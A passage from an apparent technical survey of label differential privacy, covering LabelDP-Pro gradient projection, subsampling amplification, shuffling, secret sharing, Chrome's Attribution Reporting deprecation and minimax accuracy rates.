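3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry, and divide by $n_1$.
5. Update the weights and repeat.

Clipping limits how far one example can move the sum, and the noise hides a movement of that size. This protects features and labels together, since both affect the model only through the noisy sums. But the noise affects every weight, so with 100,000 weights and $\sigma = 1$, the noise vector is about $316C$ long. The sum of 1,024 clipped gradients is at most $1{,}024C$ long, and usually much shorter because the gradients point in different directions.

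In *LabelDP-Pro*, Ghazi and colleagues use the public features to remove much of this noise. The curator doesn't need an example's label to work out what its gradient could be. It can compute the gradient for each of the $K$ possible labels, and one of these must be the true one. Over a whole batch, this gives $n_1 K$ possible gradients, and the true average is a weighted average of them. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull. Since the true average lies in the hull, the curator can replace the noisy gradient with the nearest point in it. (For the log loss, clipping doesn't take a gradient out of the hull, because the gradients for the $K$ labels average to zero when weighted by the model's predicted probabilities.)

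A batch with a single patient shows how this works. Suppose a logistic regression model with two weights gives the patient a 10% risk, and the patient's features are $x = (0.6, 0.8)$. The gradient is $0.1x$ if the patient is healthy and $-0.9x$ if the patient is ill, so the hull is the line segment between these two points. Let the patient be ill, and let the noise be $(1, -0.5)$:

| | Gradient | Distance from the true gradient |
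|---|---|---|
| True | $(-0.54, -0.72)$ | 0 |
| After adding noise | $(0.46, -1.22)$ | 1.12 |
| After projection | $(-0.42, -0.56)$ | 0.20 |

The projection discards all the noise at right angles to the segment. A real network has far more than two weights, so the projection has much more noise to discard.

To find the nearest point, let $G$ be the matrix whose columns are the possible gradients, and $\tilde{g}$ the noisy gradient. The curator looks for weights $\alpha$ that are non-negative, sum to 1 and minimize

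$$\lVert G\alpha - \tilde{g} \rVert^2.$$

For a batch of 1,024 examples, ten labels and 100,000 weights, $G$ would have about a billion entries. Ghazi and colleagues avoid storing it by computing only its products with vectors, which deep learning software can do directly. The search takes about 200 iterations at every training step, and in their tests an epoch (one pass through the data) took 1.1 to 3.8 times as long as with DP-SGD.

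Noise can still push the nearest point towards gradients for wrong labels, which sometimes made training unstable. Ghazi and colleagues therefore mix the weights $\alpha$ with equal weights on all possible gradients, typically in a three-to-one ratio. This adds some bias but prevents a few wrong labels from dominating a step.

#### Why the batch has to stay secret

DP-SGD can run for thousands of steps because each one costs very little privacy. Part of the reason is that an observer doesn't know who is in the batch. Suppose a step satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy for the examples in its batch, and each example enters the batch independently with probability $q$. If the batch stays secret, the step satisfies differential privacy for the whole dataset with

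$$\varepsilon' = \ln\bigl(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\bigr).$$

With a batch of about 1,024 out of 50,000 examples, $q$ is 2%, and a step with $\varepsilon = 1$ has $\varepsilon' = 0.035$. Researchers call this privacy amplification by subsampling. Privacy improves because a patient's label has a 98% chance of not being used in the step. An observer has to account for that chance, so even a result that would reveal a lot about the label if the patient were in the batch is only weak evidence.

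This argument requires the result to be about as likely whether or not the patient is in the batch. Ordinary differential privacy ensures that, but label DP does not, because it lets an algorithm reveal features. If the result shows whose features were in the batch, the privacy gain from sampling disappears, just as it does when a learner can see which patients did not respond. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* proves that amplification can fail completely in this way, whatever the sampling probability.

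The projection can cause the same problem. In the example with one patient, the projected gradient was $-0.7x$, a multiple of the patient's own features. Anyone who knows the features of everyone in the dataset could tell whose gradient it was. With a larger batch, the hull still depends on the features of the people in the batch, so the projected gradient can reveal who they are.

Ghazi and colleagues solve this by drawing a second batch independently of the first and projecting onto the hull of its possible gradients. Computing the hull requires no labels, and the second batch reveals nothing about who was in the first, so the projection is post-processing. The true average gradient may now lie outside the hull, but with large batches it is usually close to it.

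Using a separate batch reduces accuracy far less than amplification improves it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Ghazi and colleagues reached 91.1% accuracy with a separate batch at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Accuracy fell to 65.9% when they projected onto the hull of the same batch and added the extra noise needed without amplification. With the same batch and the lower noise level, accuracy was 91.3%, but this would not have been private enough.

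*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* also uses two batches, but it splits the gradient instead of projecting it. In logistic regression, the gradient for an example with features $x$, predicted probabilities $p$ and a one-hot label $y$ is

$$x p^{\top} - x y^{\top}.$$

Only the second part depends on the label, so the curator can compute the first part without noise, even over the whole dataset. It adds noise only to the second part, which it computes on a secret batch. If the features have length at most 1, so does the second part, while the whole gradient can have length $\sqrt{2}$. Under the version of label DP that compares a label with a blank, this difference in length halves the variance of the noise. The split also lets the curator use subsampling, which answers a question that Ghazi and colleagues left open in their 2021 paper on label DP.

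The stated $\varepsilon$ depends on how the curator draws the batches. Ghazi and colleagues explain that the usual analysis assumes each example enters each batch independently, whereas most training programs shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches. The stated $\varepsilon$ is then an approximation, so a hospital that wants the exact guarantee should draw its batches the way the analysis assumes.

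### What the curator releases

The methods also differ in what people can do with the results without using up more of the privacy budget.

| | What others receive | Guarantee | What they can do at no further privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in cells | One predicted label for each cell | Pure | Look up a prediction for anyone |
| Clustering | A dataset with noisy labels and a corrected loss | Pure | Train and compare any number of models |
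| PATE-FM | A student model, or the noisy votes behind it | Approximate | Use the student, or train new ones on the same votes |
| LabelDP-Pro | The weights of a model | Approximate | Use the model, or adapt it with other data |

With DP-SGD or LabelDP-Pro, the curator can also publish the weights after every step, because the privacy analysis already covers every noisy gradient. But retraining with a different learning rate uses the true labels again. For MNIST, Ghazi and colleagues searched 36 combinations of learning rate, training length and clipping limit, not counting the settings for the projection. Malek and colleagues point to a private selection procedure that reduces the privacy loss from such a search but modestly lowers accuracy.

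With the noisy dataset from the clustering mechanism, all 36 trials would add no privacy loss. With PATE-FM, the curator can retrain the student on the votes it has already released as often as it likes without adding privacy loss, but changing the teachers and making new queries to them adds more.

A dataset is also useful when the recipient does not want to tell the curator what it is looking for. Javanmard, Mirrokni and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Improving the Variance of Differentially Private Randomized Experiments through Clustering*, consider an advertising platform that knows which users clicked on an advertisement. The advertiser wants to know whether the advertisement works better on existing customers than on other people, but it doesn't want to give the platform its customer list. The platform can't compute noisy totals for the two groups, because it doesn't know which users are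 in each. If it releases a noisy outcome for each user instead, the advertiser can match the outcomes to its list.

Javanmard and colleagues adapt Esfandiari and colleagues' mechanism for this purpose, using non-sensitive clusters such as users' countries. (Their privacy theorem has the same $1/\sigma$ term, so it needs the same correction.) The platform handles users who saw the advertisement separately from those who didn't, and releases the probabilities the advertiser needs to remove all the bias. Differences within clusters then add variance to the estimated effect instead of a permanent error. In their main simulations, the platform redraws 80% of the outcomes. At that rate, the bound on the added variance includes 24 times the variance that differences within clusters would contribute without privacy.

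## Reducing the trust placed in the curator

A curator needs true labels only to compute noisy totals, votes or gradients. Several arrangements can produce much the same results without showing any one party all the labels. Instead of trusting a single curator, people then have to trust that certain parties won't collude, or that a piece of hardware has no flaw.

### Shuffling

In the shuffle model, each label holder lightly randomizes their label and encrypts the report so that only the learner can read it. They send it to an intermediary called the shuffler, which removes names and other identifiers, puts the reports in random order and passes them on. The learner can then read every report but doesn't know who sent it. *The Limits of Pan Privacy and Shuffle Privacy for Learning and Estimation* (Cheu and Ullman, 2020) names Google's PROCHLO as a system that does this at scale.

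Labels are hard to shuffle because a learner needs to know which features each label belongs to. If a patient's report includes their age, sex and postcode, anyone who knows those features can still identify the report, so shuffling achieves nothing. If the report contains only the diagnosis, the learner can count ill patients but can't learn who is at risk. Both problems can be avoided by sorting the examples into groups with similar features and shuffling the labels within each group. The learner then knows how many reports in each group are marked "ill", but not which patients they came from.

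For yes/no labels, we can calculate how much privacy this adds. Suppose a group has $n$ patients, each of whom flips their diagnosis with probability $\alpha$, and the learner sees $m$ reports of "ill". The worst case for a patient's privacy is that everyone else in the group is healthy. If this patient is healthy too, all $n$ patients are equally likely to have sent any given report of "ill", so the chance that this patient sent one is $m/n$. It follows that the same count is

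$$\frac{m}{n} \cdot \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} + \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right) \cdot \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

times as likely if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy.

With 10,000 patients and $\alpha = 1\%$, the learner expects about 100 false reports of "ill", and a count of 100 gives a factor of exactly 1, which reveals nothing. A count of 70 or lower happens about once in a thousand times, and even 70 gives a factor of 0.70. Without shuffling, the patient's own report could give a factor of 99. The table shows the resulting guarantees for a group of 10,000 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and the standard deviation of the learner's estimate of the number of ill patients.

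| Chance of flipping | $\varepsilon$ of each report | $\varepsilon$ after shuffling | Standard deviation | Standard deviation at the same $\varepsilon$ without shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.08 | 38 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.38 | 10 | 260 |
| 0.27% | 5.9 | 1.0 | 5 | 96 |

In the last row, the randomization is so light that 99.7% of the reports are true. This makes the shuffled estimate almost as good as a curator's, but it also lets the shuffler and the learner match almost every patient to the right diagnosis if they compare records. Esfandiari and colleagues point out that in real systems such as RAPPOR, one company operates both servers, which limits the benefit.

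The gain also depends on the other patients. If half of the 10,000 show their reports to the learner, the rest are hidden among only 5,000, and at a 10% flip rate $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.08 to about 0.12. Small groups also raise $\varepsilon$, which is 0.32 for a group of 1,000 patients. A learner can make the groups larger by combining less similar patients, but shuffling then erases real differences in risk between them.

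### Passing labels between users

Esfandiari and colleagues propose a peer-to-peer mechanism that needs no shuffler. It uses the same kind of clusters as their centralized mechanism, but only for yes/no labels:

1. Each user flips their own label with a small probability $\alpha$.
2. Each user picks a random member of their cluster, possibly themselves, and asks for that person's noisy label.
3. With probability $\theta$, the user sends the learner their own features together with the label they received. Otherwise they send nothing.

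The learner gets a dataset with features and labels, but almost every label comes from another person in the same cluster. Two users may pick the same person, so some labels appear several times and others not at all.

#### What the learner can find out

Esfandiari and colleagues prove a bound with explicit constants. If every cluster has at least $s \ge 2/\alpha$ members, the learner's dataset satisfies label DP with

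$$\varepsilon = \theta \ln\left(e + \frac{3}{s\alpha}\right) + \sqrt{\theta}\,\xi \ln\left(1 + \frac{3}{\sqrt{s\alpha}}\right), \qquad \delta = \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha \xi^2}{4(\alpha + 1/s)(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

Here $\xi$ is a number between 0 and $3\alpha\sqrt{\theta s(1-\alpha)}$ that sets the tradeoff between $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With 10% of labels flipped, one user in ten reporting and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the bound gives $\varepsilon = 0.28$ for clusters of 10,000 and 0.16 for clusters of 100,000. The bound never falls below $\theta$, however large the clusters are. If everyone reports, it gives $\varepsilon = 1.6$ for clusters of 10,000.

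This is too pessimistic, because the term $\theta$ comes from a shortcut in the proof that drops a factor of about $e^{-\theta}$. A simpler argument gives a better bound. After users flip their labels, the learner receives random draws from the cluster's pool, and the odds of each draw depend only on how many labels in the pool are "ill", which is exactly what a shuffler would reveal. By post-processing, the peer-to-peer mechanism is therefore at least as private towards the learner as shuffling. For a cluster of 10,000, this means $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.08 even if everyone reports, so there is no need to discard nine reports in ten.

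#### What other users can find out

The guarantee is much weaker towards the user who receives a label, since that user knows whose it is. The only protection is the flip, which gives

$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

or 2.2 when $\alpha = 10\%$. Esfandiari and colleagues add that any particular user receives a given person's label with probability only $1/s$, and that each user sees just one bit. However, the chance that *somebody* else in a large cluster receives it is about 63%. A dishonest user could also ask a chosen neighbour instead of a random one, and would then get a label that is right nine times in ten.

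The learner must therefore not collude with the other users. If it secretly controls 1,000 accounts in a cluster, it can collect up to 1,000 noisy labels with names attached. The basic design also leaves messages between users unencrypted, so a learner that intercepted them could link a name to every noisy label that someone requested. In both cases, the labels the learner sees are still noisy.

Users could get the effect of a shuffler by agreeing on a random permutation of the cluster, so that each label goes to exactly one person. They would have to keep the permutation secret from the learner, and Esfandiari and colleagues note that this requires a separate cryptographic protocol.

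#### The error that remains

With $n$ users and models of dimension $d$ (a measure of how flexible they are), the bound on the learned model's excess risk is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \ln(1/\gamma)}{\theta n}} + \phi + \alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the probability that the bound fails and $\phi$ is the cluster heterogeneity. More users shrink the first term but not the other two.

Esfandiari and colleagues explain that the mechanism supplies no corrected loss because no single party knows how the labels were randomized. But the learner can know $\alpha$, a setting of the protocol, and this is enough to remove the effect of the flips, as with randomized response. Suppose 10% of people in a cluster of 10,000 are ill, 10% of labels flip and everyone reports. The corrected count of ill patients then has a standard deviation of about 61, compared with 38 for shuffling, because drawing labels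 at random adds noise.

The learner can't correct for differences in risk within the cluster, because everyone's label comes from the same pool. Shuffling has the same limitation.

### Splitting each label between servers

Steinke describes another approach, in which several servers share the curator's job. At least one server must be honest, but nobody needs to know which. The approach uses secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces.

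Suppose there are three servers, and all sums wrap around at 100,000, as on a five-digit counter. A patient who is ill wants to contribute a 1. The patient's phone picks two random numbers, say 41,700 and 26,800, and then chooses the third, 31,501, so that the total wraps around to 1. It sends one number to each server. Any two of the numbers are completely random, so two servers learn nothing about the diagnosis even if they pool their numbers.

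Each server then adds up the shares it received from all patients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and publishes the result. The sum of the three published numbers is the number of ill patients plus three lots of noise. Each server has to add the full amount because two dishonest servers could subtract their own noise, leaving only the honest server's. Steinke's guarantee is

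$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this gives $\varepsilon = 0.98$. The noise in the count has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{3}$, or about 8.7 patients, whether there are a thousand patients or fifty thousand. If a single curator added noise with the same $\sigma$, the standard deviation would be 5.

#### Why this suits labels

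Secret sharing avoids the problem that labels cause for shuffling, because a share reveals nothing on its own and can stay attached to the patient's public features. The servers can also wait until the data arrive to choose which groups of patients to count.

They can also compute weighted sums, because each server can multiply a share by a public number before adding it up. This is enough to train a logistic regression model. If patient $i$ has features $x_i$ and a label $y_i$ of 0 or 1, the total log loss of a model with weights $w$ is

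$$\sum_i \ln\bigl(1 + e^{w \cdot x_i}\bigr) - w \cdot \sum_i y_i x_i.$$

The first sum contains no labels, so anyone can compute it. The labels matter only through the weighted sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$. To compute it, the servers have to round the features to whole units, such as thousandths, and let their sums wrap around at a larger number. If each patient's feature vector has length at most 1, changing one label moves this sum by at most 1, and the same $\sigma$ is enough. The servers can publish the noisy sum once, and data scientists can then fit the model as often as they like.

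Training a neural network requires a new sum at every step, but the same approach works in principle. Anyone can compute an example's clipped gradient for each possible label, as the curator does in LabelDP-Pro, and the label only determines which gradient to use. The sum of the selected gradients is again a weighted sum of secret-shared bits. The servers would have to compute a gradient for every possible label of every example, and each released sum would add to the total privacy loss.

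#### How it can fail

Privacy fails only if all the servers collude, in which case they can add up any patient's three shares and get the true diagnosis. If a shuffler and a learner collude, the diagnoses they see still contain whatever noise the patients added.

The servers are also less independent if they run the same software or rent machines from the same company, since one flaw could expose them all. Steinke prefers servers that belong to separate organisations, because the leadership of a single organisation could presumably override the protections. The organisations could be rival companies that both gain from pooling their users' data, or one could be an outside body contracted to run a server.

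Accuracy, however, depends on every server and every patient being honest. One dishonest server can publish any total it likes. A dishonest patient can send shares that add up to 500 instead of 1, and the servers can't detect this because each share looks random. Steinke leaves protection against such faults to future work and suggests using verifiable secret sharing.

### Joint computation and trusted hardware

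Some of a curator's tasks require more than addition. To predict the most common label in a cell, a curator compares noisy counts and publishes only the label with the highest one. Servers that hold shares could publish every count, but that reveals more and so needs more noise.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute any agreed function of their secret inputs while revealing only the result. To find the option with the largest count, Steinke has each server add Laplace noise to its share of every count. The servers then use multi-party computation only to combine the noisy shares and find the largest total. The noise from one honest server is enough for privacy.

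In 2020, Steinke judged it infeasible to run such cryptographic protocols directly among thousands or millions of people with phones. Cheu and Ullman add that general-purpose protocols take several rounds and need every participant to stay online throughout. A less demanding option is for people to send shares of their data to a few large servers, which do most of the computation among themselves. The privacy guarantee also becomes computational, meaning it holds only against attackers who can't break the cryptography.

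Secure aggregation is a more limited protocol that uses far fewer resources and reveals only the sum of everyone's messages. If each label holder adds a little noise, the sum can contain as much noise as a curator would have added. Cheu and Ullman treat secure aggregation as equivalent to shuffling, since shuffled reports contain no more information than a count of each kind of report.

Shuffling can't imitate everything a curator does, whereas Steinke notes that multi-party computation can, given enough computing power. Cheu and Ullman consider a dataset in which each person has $d$ yes/no attributes and the task is to find the most common one. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a curator needs a number of people proportional to $\log d$. Under a mild robustness condition, a shuffle protocol needs at least about $\sqrt{d}$, and a local protocol at least about $d \log d$. With a million attributes and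 constants left out, that is 14 people for a curator, 1,000 for a shuffle protocol and 14 million for a local protocol. These bounds are for protocols that protect whole records, so they don't apply directly to labels with public features.

Another approach uses trusted hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read, and can send a signed statement of which program is running. Label holders check the statement, then send their true labels encrypted for that program. The program can run any central method at close to normal speed and as accurately as a curator could. People have to trust the chip's maker and trust that someone competent has inspected the program. If an attacker finds a way to read the sealed memory, they can see every true label inside it.

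### How browsers measure advertising

Advertising was a large practical test of these ideas. The label is whether a person who saw an advertisement went on to buy something. Ad networks usually learn this by following people from site to site with third-party cookies. But a browser handles both the advertisement and the purchase, so it can match them itself and release only a noisy result.

Chrome's Attribution Reporting API, an interface that websites could call for this purpose, offered two kinds of result:

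- **Event-level reports** described single advertisements. The browser sometimes replaced the true outcome with a random one before sending it, which is randomized response on the user's own device. The network could attach each noisy label to what it knew about the advertisement and train a model on the result.
- **Summary reports** gave totals. The browser encrypted its contributions, and a service running on trusted hardware added them up and put noise on the totals. These could be much more accurate for large groups, but they contained no labels for single advertisements.

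A reviewer makes a similar comparison between the two parts of Google's design in W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026), a review by the technical architecture group of the web's main standards body. The reviewer says the more immediate part gives advertisers more information but leaks more about users.

In October 2025, Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* announced that the company would retire both parts of the interface on Chrome and Android, citing low adoption. Lin (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gives the underlying reason as Chrome's decision to keep third-party cookies, which let advertisers go on measuring sales as before. Most other browser makers had also shown no interest in launching the interface. Web Platform DX's *Attribution reporting* lists support in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari.

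Lin scheduled the more accurate part, the computation of summary reports, to stop first, by late December 2025. Chrome 144 deprecated the whole interface in January 2026. In June 2026, about 19.7% of page loads still used it. (Lin attributes such high figures to a few advertising scripts that run on many sites.) The developers therefore proposed removing it gradually, by first replacing the working code with an empty stub in Chrome 152 and later deleting the stub.

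Google's *Chrome 152* (2026), the release notes for 25 August, recorded the removal of Private Aggregation, an interface related to Attribution Reporting. Two weeks later, Google's *Chrome 153* (2026) listed the planned removal of Attribution Reporting itself under "Deprecations and removals". Papers from 2021 to 2024 that present Attribution Reporting as the coming standard are therefore out of date.

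#### The proposed replacement

Employees of Google, Mozilla and Meta are now editing a common standard, named Attribution, at the W3C. Chrome's *Intent to Prototype* describes it as a multi-browser effort that draws on earlier designs from Google, from Meta and Mozilla, and from the team behind Safari's browser engine. The document gives no release date.

The draft adds noise to the total of many reports instead of to each one. The browser stores a record of the advertisements it has shown, matches a purchase to them on the device, and sends the outcome to an aggregation service, which combines it with many others. In August 2026, the W3C TAG praised adding noise to the total because it avoids the "utility collapse" of local differential privacy, and also approved of keeping the matching on the device.

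The reviewers' main objections concern trust. The draft leaves the governance of the aggregation services out of scope, although the privacy guarantee depends on those services. A website must choose from the services that the browser supports, so users rely on the browser's maker to pick honest ones. The reviewers also say that the formal guarantee rests on assumptions that, according to the draft itself, cannot hold.

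An advertiser could also arrange for a batch to contain very few people, or mostly reports whose contents it already knows. Noise on the total should still protect anyone whose report the advertiser doesn't know, but how well depends on $\varepsilon$. The draft standard lets each browser choose the settings that determine privacy, and the reviewers consider its minimum requirements weak. Two browsers could both comply and give their users very different protection.

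The reviewers also object that the interface would be on by default, including for third parties embedded in a page, so people would have to opt out. They do like that websites can't detect the opt-out and so can't penalize anyone for using it.

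## The cost in accuracy: what the theorems say

When a hospital counts how many of 10,000 patients are ill at $\varepsilon = 1$, privacy noise gives the count a standard deviation of about 96 patients in the local model and 1.4 in the central model. The local figure is larger because every patient adds noise. Each debiased report has a variance of $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2$, or 0.92, so 10,000 independent reports have a total variance of about 9,200, or $96^2$. In the central model, a curator adds Laplace noise only once, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$ regardless of the number of patients.

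The hospital divides the count by $n$ to get the share of patients who are ill. For small $\varepsilon$, the error in the share is of order $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})$ in the local model and $1/(\varepsilon n)$ in the central model.

How much this matters depends on how uncertain the answer already was. If every patient has a 10% risk of illness, the number of ill patients among 10,000 varies by chance with a standard deviation of 30. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the curator's noise raises this to 30.03, while local noise raises it to 101. In the estimated share of ill patients, local noise and chance variation both shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the local noise stays about three times as large however many patients there are. To estimate the risk as precisely as without privacy, the local learner needs 11 times as many patients at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 1,100 times as many at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.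 With a curator, 2,300 patients are enough to make the privacy noise smaller than the chance variation, even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### Predicting from features

A model has to estimate a different risk for each combination of features, so it can't simply average over everyone. Zhao and colleagues work out what this costs in terms of minimax rates. A minimax rate describes how quickly the error of the best possible algorithm shrinks as the data grow, on the hardest problem that satisfies certain assumptions. Theirs are, in plain words:

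- People with similar features have similar label probabilities. If two people's features are a distance $r$ apart, the probabilities differ by at most a constant times $r^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the smoothness.
- No part of the feature space is nearly empty. (Zhao and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption.)
- The feature space has no very sharp corners.
- In classification, close calls are rare. The chance that the two likeliest labels have probabilities within $t$ of each other is at most a constant times $t^{\gamma}$.
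- In regression, where the labels are numbers, the labels lie in a fixed range.

The table gives their rates for regression with $d$ features, $N$ examples and $\varepsilon$ up to 1. The last three columns give the values for $\beta = 1$, $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving out all constants. The error is the excess risk, measured in squared error.

| | Rate | $N = 10^4$ | $N = 10^6$ | $N = 10^8$ |
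|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Central, label or full DP | $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} + (\varepsilon N)^{-2\beta/(\beta+d)}$ | 0.02 | 0.0015 | 0.00012 |
| Local label DP | $(N\varepsilon^2)^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Local full DP | $(N\varepsilon^2)^{-\beta/(\beta+d)}$ | 0.22 | 0.046 | 0.01 |

With $\gamma = 1$, the rates for classification have the same exponents.

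Under local label DP, $N$ examples are worth about $N\varepsilon^2$ examples with true labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learner needs 100 million examples to reach the error that a million would give without privacy. Local full DP needs 100 billion, because each person must also add noise to their features. Protecting only the labels therefore helps a great deal in the local model, but Zhao and colleagues find that in the central model it improves the error by at most a constant factor.

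#### Why the central penalty fades

Suppose a learner predicts a patient's label by averaging the labels of the $k$ patients with the most similar features. With two features and $\beta = 1$, the squared error has three parts, again without constants:

- $k/N$, because the neighbours are not exactly like the patient. A larger $k$ brings in people who are less similar.
- $1/k$, from chance variation in the neighbours' labels.
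- Privacy noise, which is $1/(k\varepsilon^2)$ if every label has its own noise and $1/(k\varepsilon)^2$ if a curator adds noise once to the average.

(A curator would average within fixed cells, so that each label counts only once, but the arithmetic is the same.)

With a million examples and no privacy, the best choice is $k = 1{,}000$, which makes the first two parts 0.001 each. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, local noise adds 0.1. The learner can reduce it by averaging over 10,000 neighbours, but these are less similar to the patient, and the error is still around 0.01. The curator's noise adds only 0.0001 at $k = 1{,}000$, so the curator can keep the smaller neighbourhood.

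By this calculation, central privacy adds 50% to the error with 10,000 examples, 5% with a million and 0.5% with 100 million. The penalty fades faster than in the table, where adding the two terms of the rate overstates it. (A rate without constants can only tell us which term dominates.)

The curator's noise is smaller than the chance variation when $k$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With many features, too few people are similar enough to form a group that large. For $\beta = 1$, the rates imply that the central penalty starts to fade when $N$ passes $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 examples with two features but a trillion with ten. With ten features and a million examples, the formulas give an error of 0.1 without privacy and about 0.2 under both central and local label DP, so they show no clear advantage for the curator.

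Because the rates leave out constants, they can also understate how much accuracy local label DP loses. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the local rate equals the rate without privacy, but the hospital in the counting example needed 11 times as many patients at that $\varepsilon$.

#### Labels with no upper limit

For labels $Y$ with no natural maximum, such as hospital bills, Zhao and colleagues assume only that the average of $|Y|^p$ is finite for some $p \ge 2$. With $p = 2$, the labels need only have a finite variance, and a larger $p$ requires extreme values to be rarer.

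Without privacy, extreme labels don't change the rate. With privacy, the holder or the curator has to clip the labels before adding noise. The best clipping range widens as the amount of data grows, so the noise per label grows as well. These are the errors for a million examples with the same settings as before:

| | $p = 2$ | $p = 4$ | Fixed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
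| Central, label or full DP | 0.0042 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 |
| Local label DP | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Local full DP | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.046 |

In the local model, privacy multiplies the data needed by a factor that grows as the target error shrinks. At $p = 2$, the error shrinks only as $N^{-1/3}$, compared with $N^{-1/2}$ without privacy. To reach an error of 0.001, the local learner needs 100 billion examples, 100,000 times as many as without privacy.

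At $p = 2$, the central penalty also doesn't fade as $N$ grows, because both terms of the central rate shrink as $N^{-1/2}$. The curator therefore always needs about $1/\varepsilon$ times as much data as it would without privacy. For any larger $p$, the penalty fades as $N$ grows.

### The number of possible labels

With $K$ possible diagnoses instead of two, the gap between the models can widen. The sharpest results are for convex optimization, in which the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the model's weights, with no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. This includes logistic regression but not neural networks. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the allowed weights lie in a region of diameter $R$, the excess risk without privacy is of order $RL/\sqrt{n}$. Chua and colleagues prove that the best local algorithm with a pure guarantee multiplies this by

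$$\sqrt{\max\left\{\frac{K e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2},\ 1\right\}}.$$

The factor behaves differently in three privacy regimes. The table compares it with the earlier bound for plain randomized response, with constants left out.

| Regime | Randomized response | Best local algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| High privacy, $\varepsilon \le 1$ | $K/\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{K}/\varepsilon$ |
| Medium privacy, $1 \le \varepsilon \le \ln K$ | $K/e^{\varepsilon}$ | $\sqrt{K/e^{\varepsilon}}$ |
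| Low privacy, $\varepsilon \ge \ln K$ | $1$ | $1$ |

With a hundred diagnoses at $\varepsilon = 1$, the more exact formulas give error factors of 58 for randomized response and 9.6 for the best algorithm. The data needed for a given error grows with the square of the factor, so randomized response needs roughly 3,400 times as much data as learning without privacy, and the best algorithm needs roughly 92 times as much. At $\varepsilon = 3$, they need 27 and 5.5 times as much, respectively. Above $\varepsilon = \ln 100$, or 4.6, local label DP increases the error by at most a constant factor.

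The algorithm in which each holder sends a random subset of the labels achieves this. Researchers already knew how to get $\sqrt{K}$ with an approximate guarantee. Chua and colleagues also noticed that a vector-noise method from 2013 gives $\sqrt{K}/\varepsilon$ with a pure guarantee, but it needs several rounds of communication and does not improve between $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = \ln K$.

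The proof that no local algorithm can do better uses a problem in which the features are useless and every label has a probability slightly above or below $1/K$. To find good weights, the learner must estimate all $K$ probabilities, and an earlier theorem limits how accurately anyone can do that from local reports. This limit holds even if the learner can question people repeatedly, as long as the whole exchange satisfies pure local label DP. The proof requires $n$ to be at least of order $K^2 e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2$, which is about 9,000 examples for a hundred labels at $\varepsilon = 1$. For smaller datasets, the best achievable error is still unknown.

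#### When many labels are cheap

Zhao and colleagues' bound for local classification depends much less on the number of labels, $K$, than Chua and colleagues' bound does. In Zhao and colleagues' setting, the data needed grows in proportion to $\ln K$, so going from ten labels to a hundred doubles it. Under Chua and colleagues' bound, it grows in proportion to $K$, so the same change requires ten times as much data.

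The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Suppose 10,000 patients send random subsets of a hundred diagnoses at $\varepsilon = 1$. The learner's count for each diagnosis has an error with a standard deviation of about 192. The learner can pick the most common diagnosis if its lead clearly exceeds the largest error, which is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, or 480 patients. This largest error grows very slowly with the number of diagnoses. In Chua and colleagues' hard case, all hundred errors matter, and the vector they form has a length of $192 \times \sqrt{100}$, or about 1,900, which grows with $\sqrt{K}$.

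#### What a curator can achieve

In the central model, the error in convex optimization depends only weakly on $K$. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *On Convex Optimization with Semi-Sensitive Features*, give an algorithm with an approximate guarantee whose excess risk is at most of order

$$RL \cdot \frac{\bigl(\ln(1/\delta) \cdot \ln K\bigr)^{1/4}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon n}},$$

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Raising the number of labels from 10 to 1,000 multiplies this by about 1.3 if $\delta$ stays the same, whereas the best local error at $\varepsilon = 1$ grows tenfold. (This central bound is for the loss on the training data, while Chua and colleagues' is for new cases.)

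The algorithm keeps a guess about every example's label, in the form of a probability for each of the $K$ labels. All the probabilities start out equal. Each time training needs an average gradient, the curator does the following:

1. It computes the average gradient from the guesses.
2. It checks, with some noise, whether the result is close to the average gradient for the true labels.
3. If so, it uses the result from the guesses.
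4. If not, it adds noise to the true average gradient and uses this to correct the guesses. Then it checks again.

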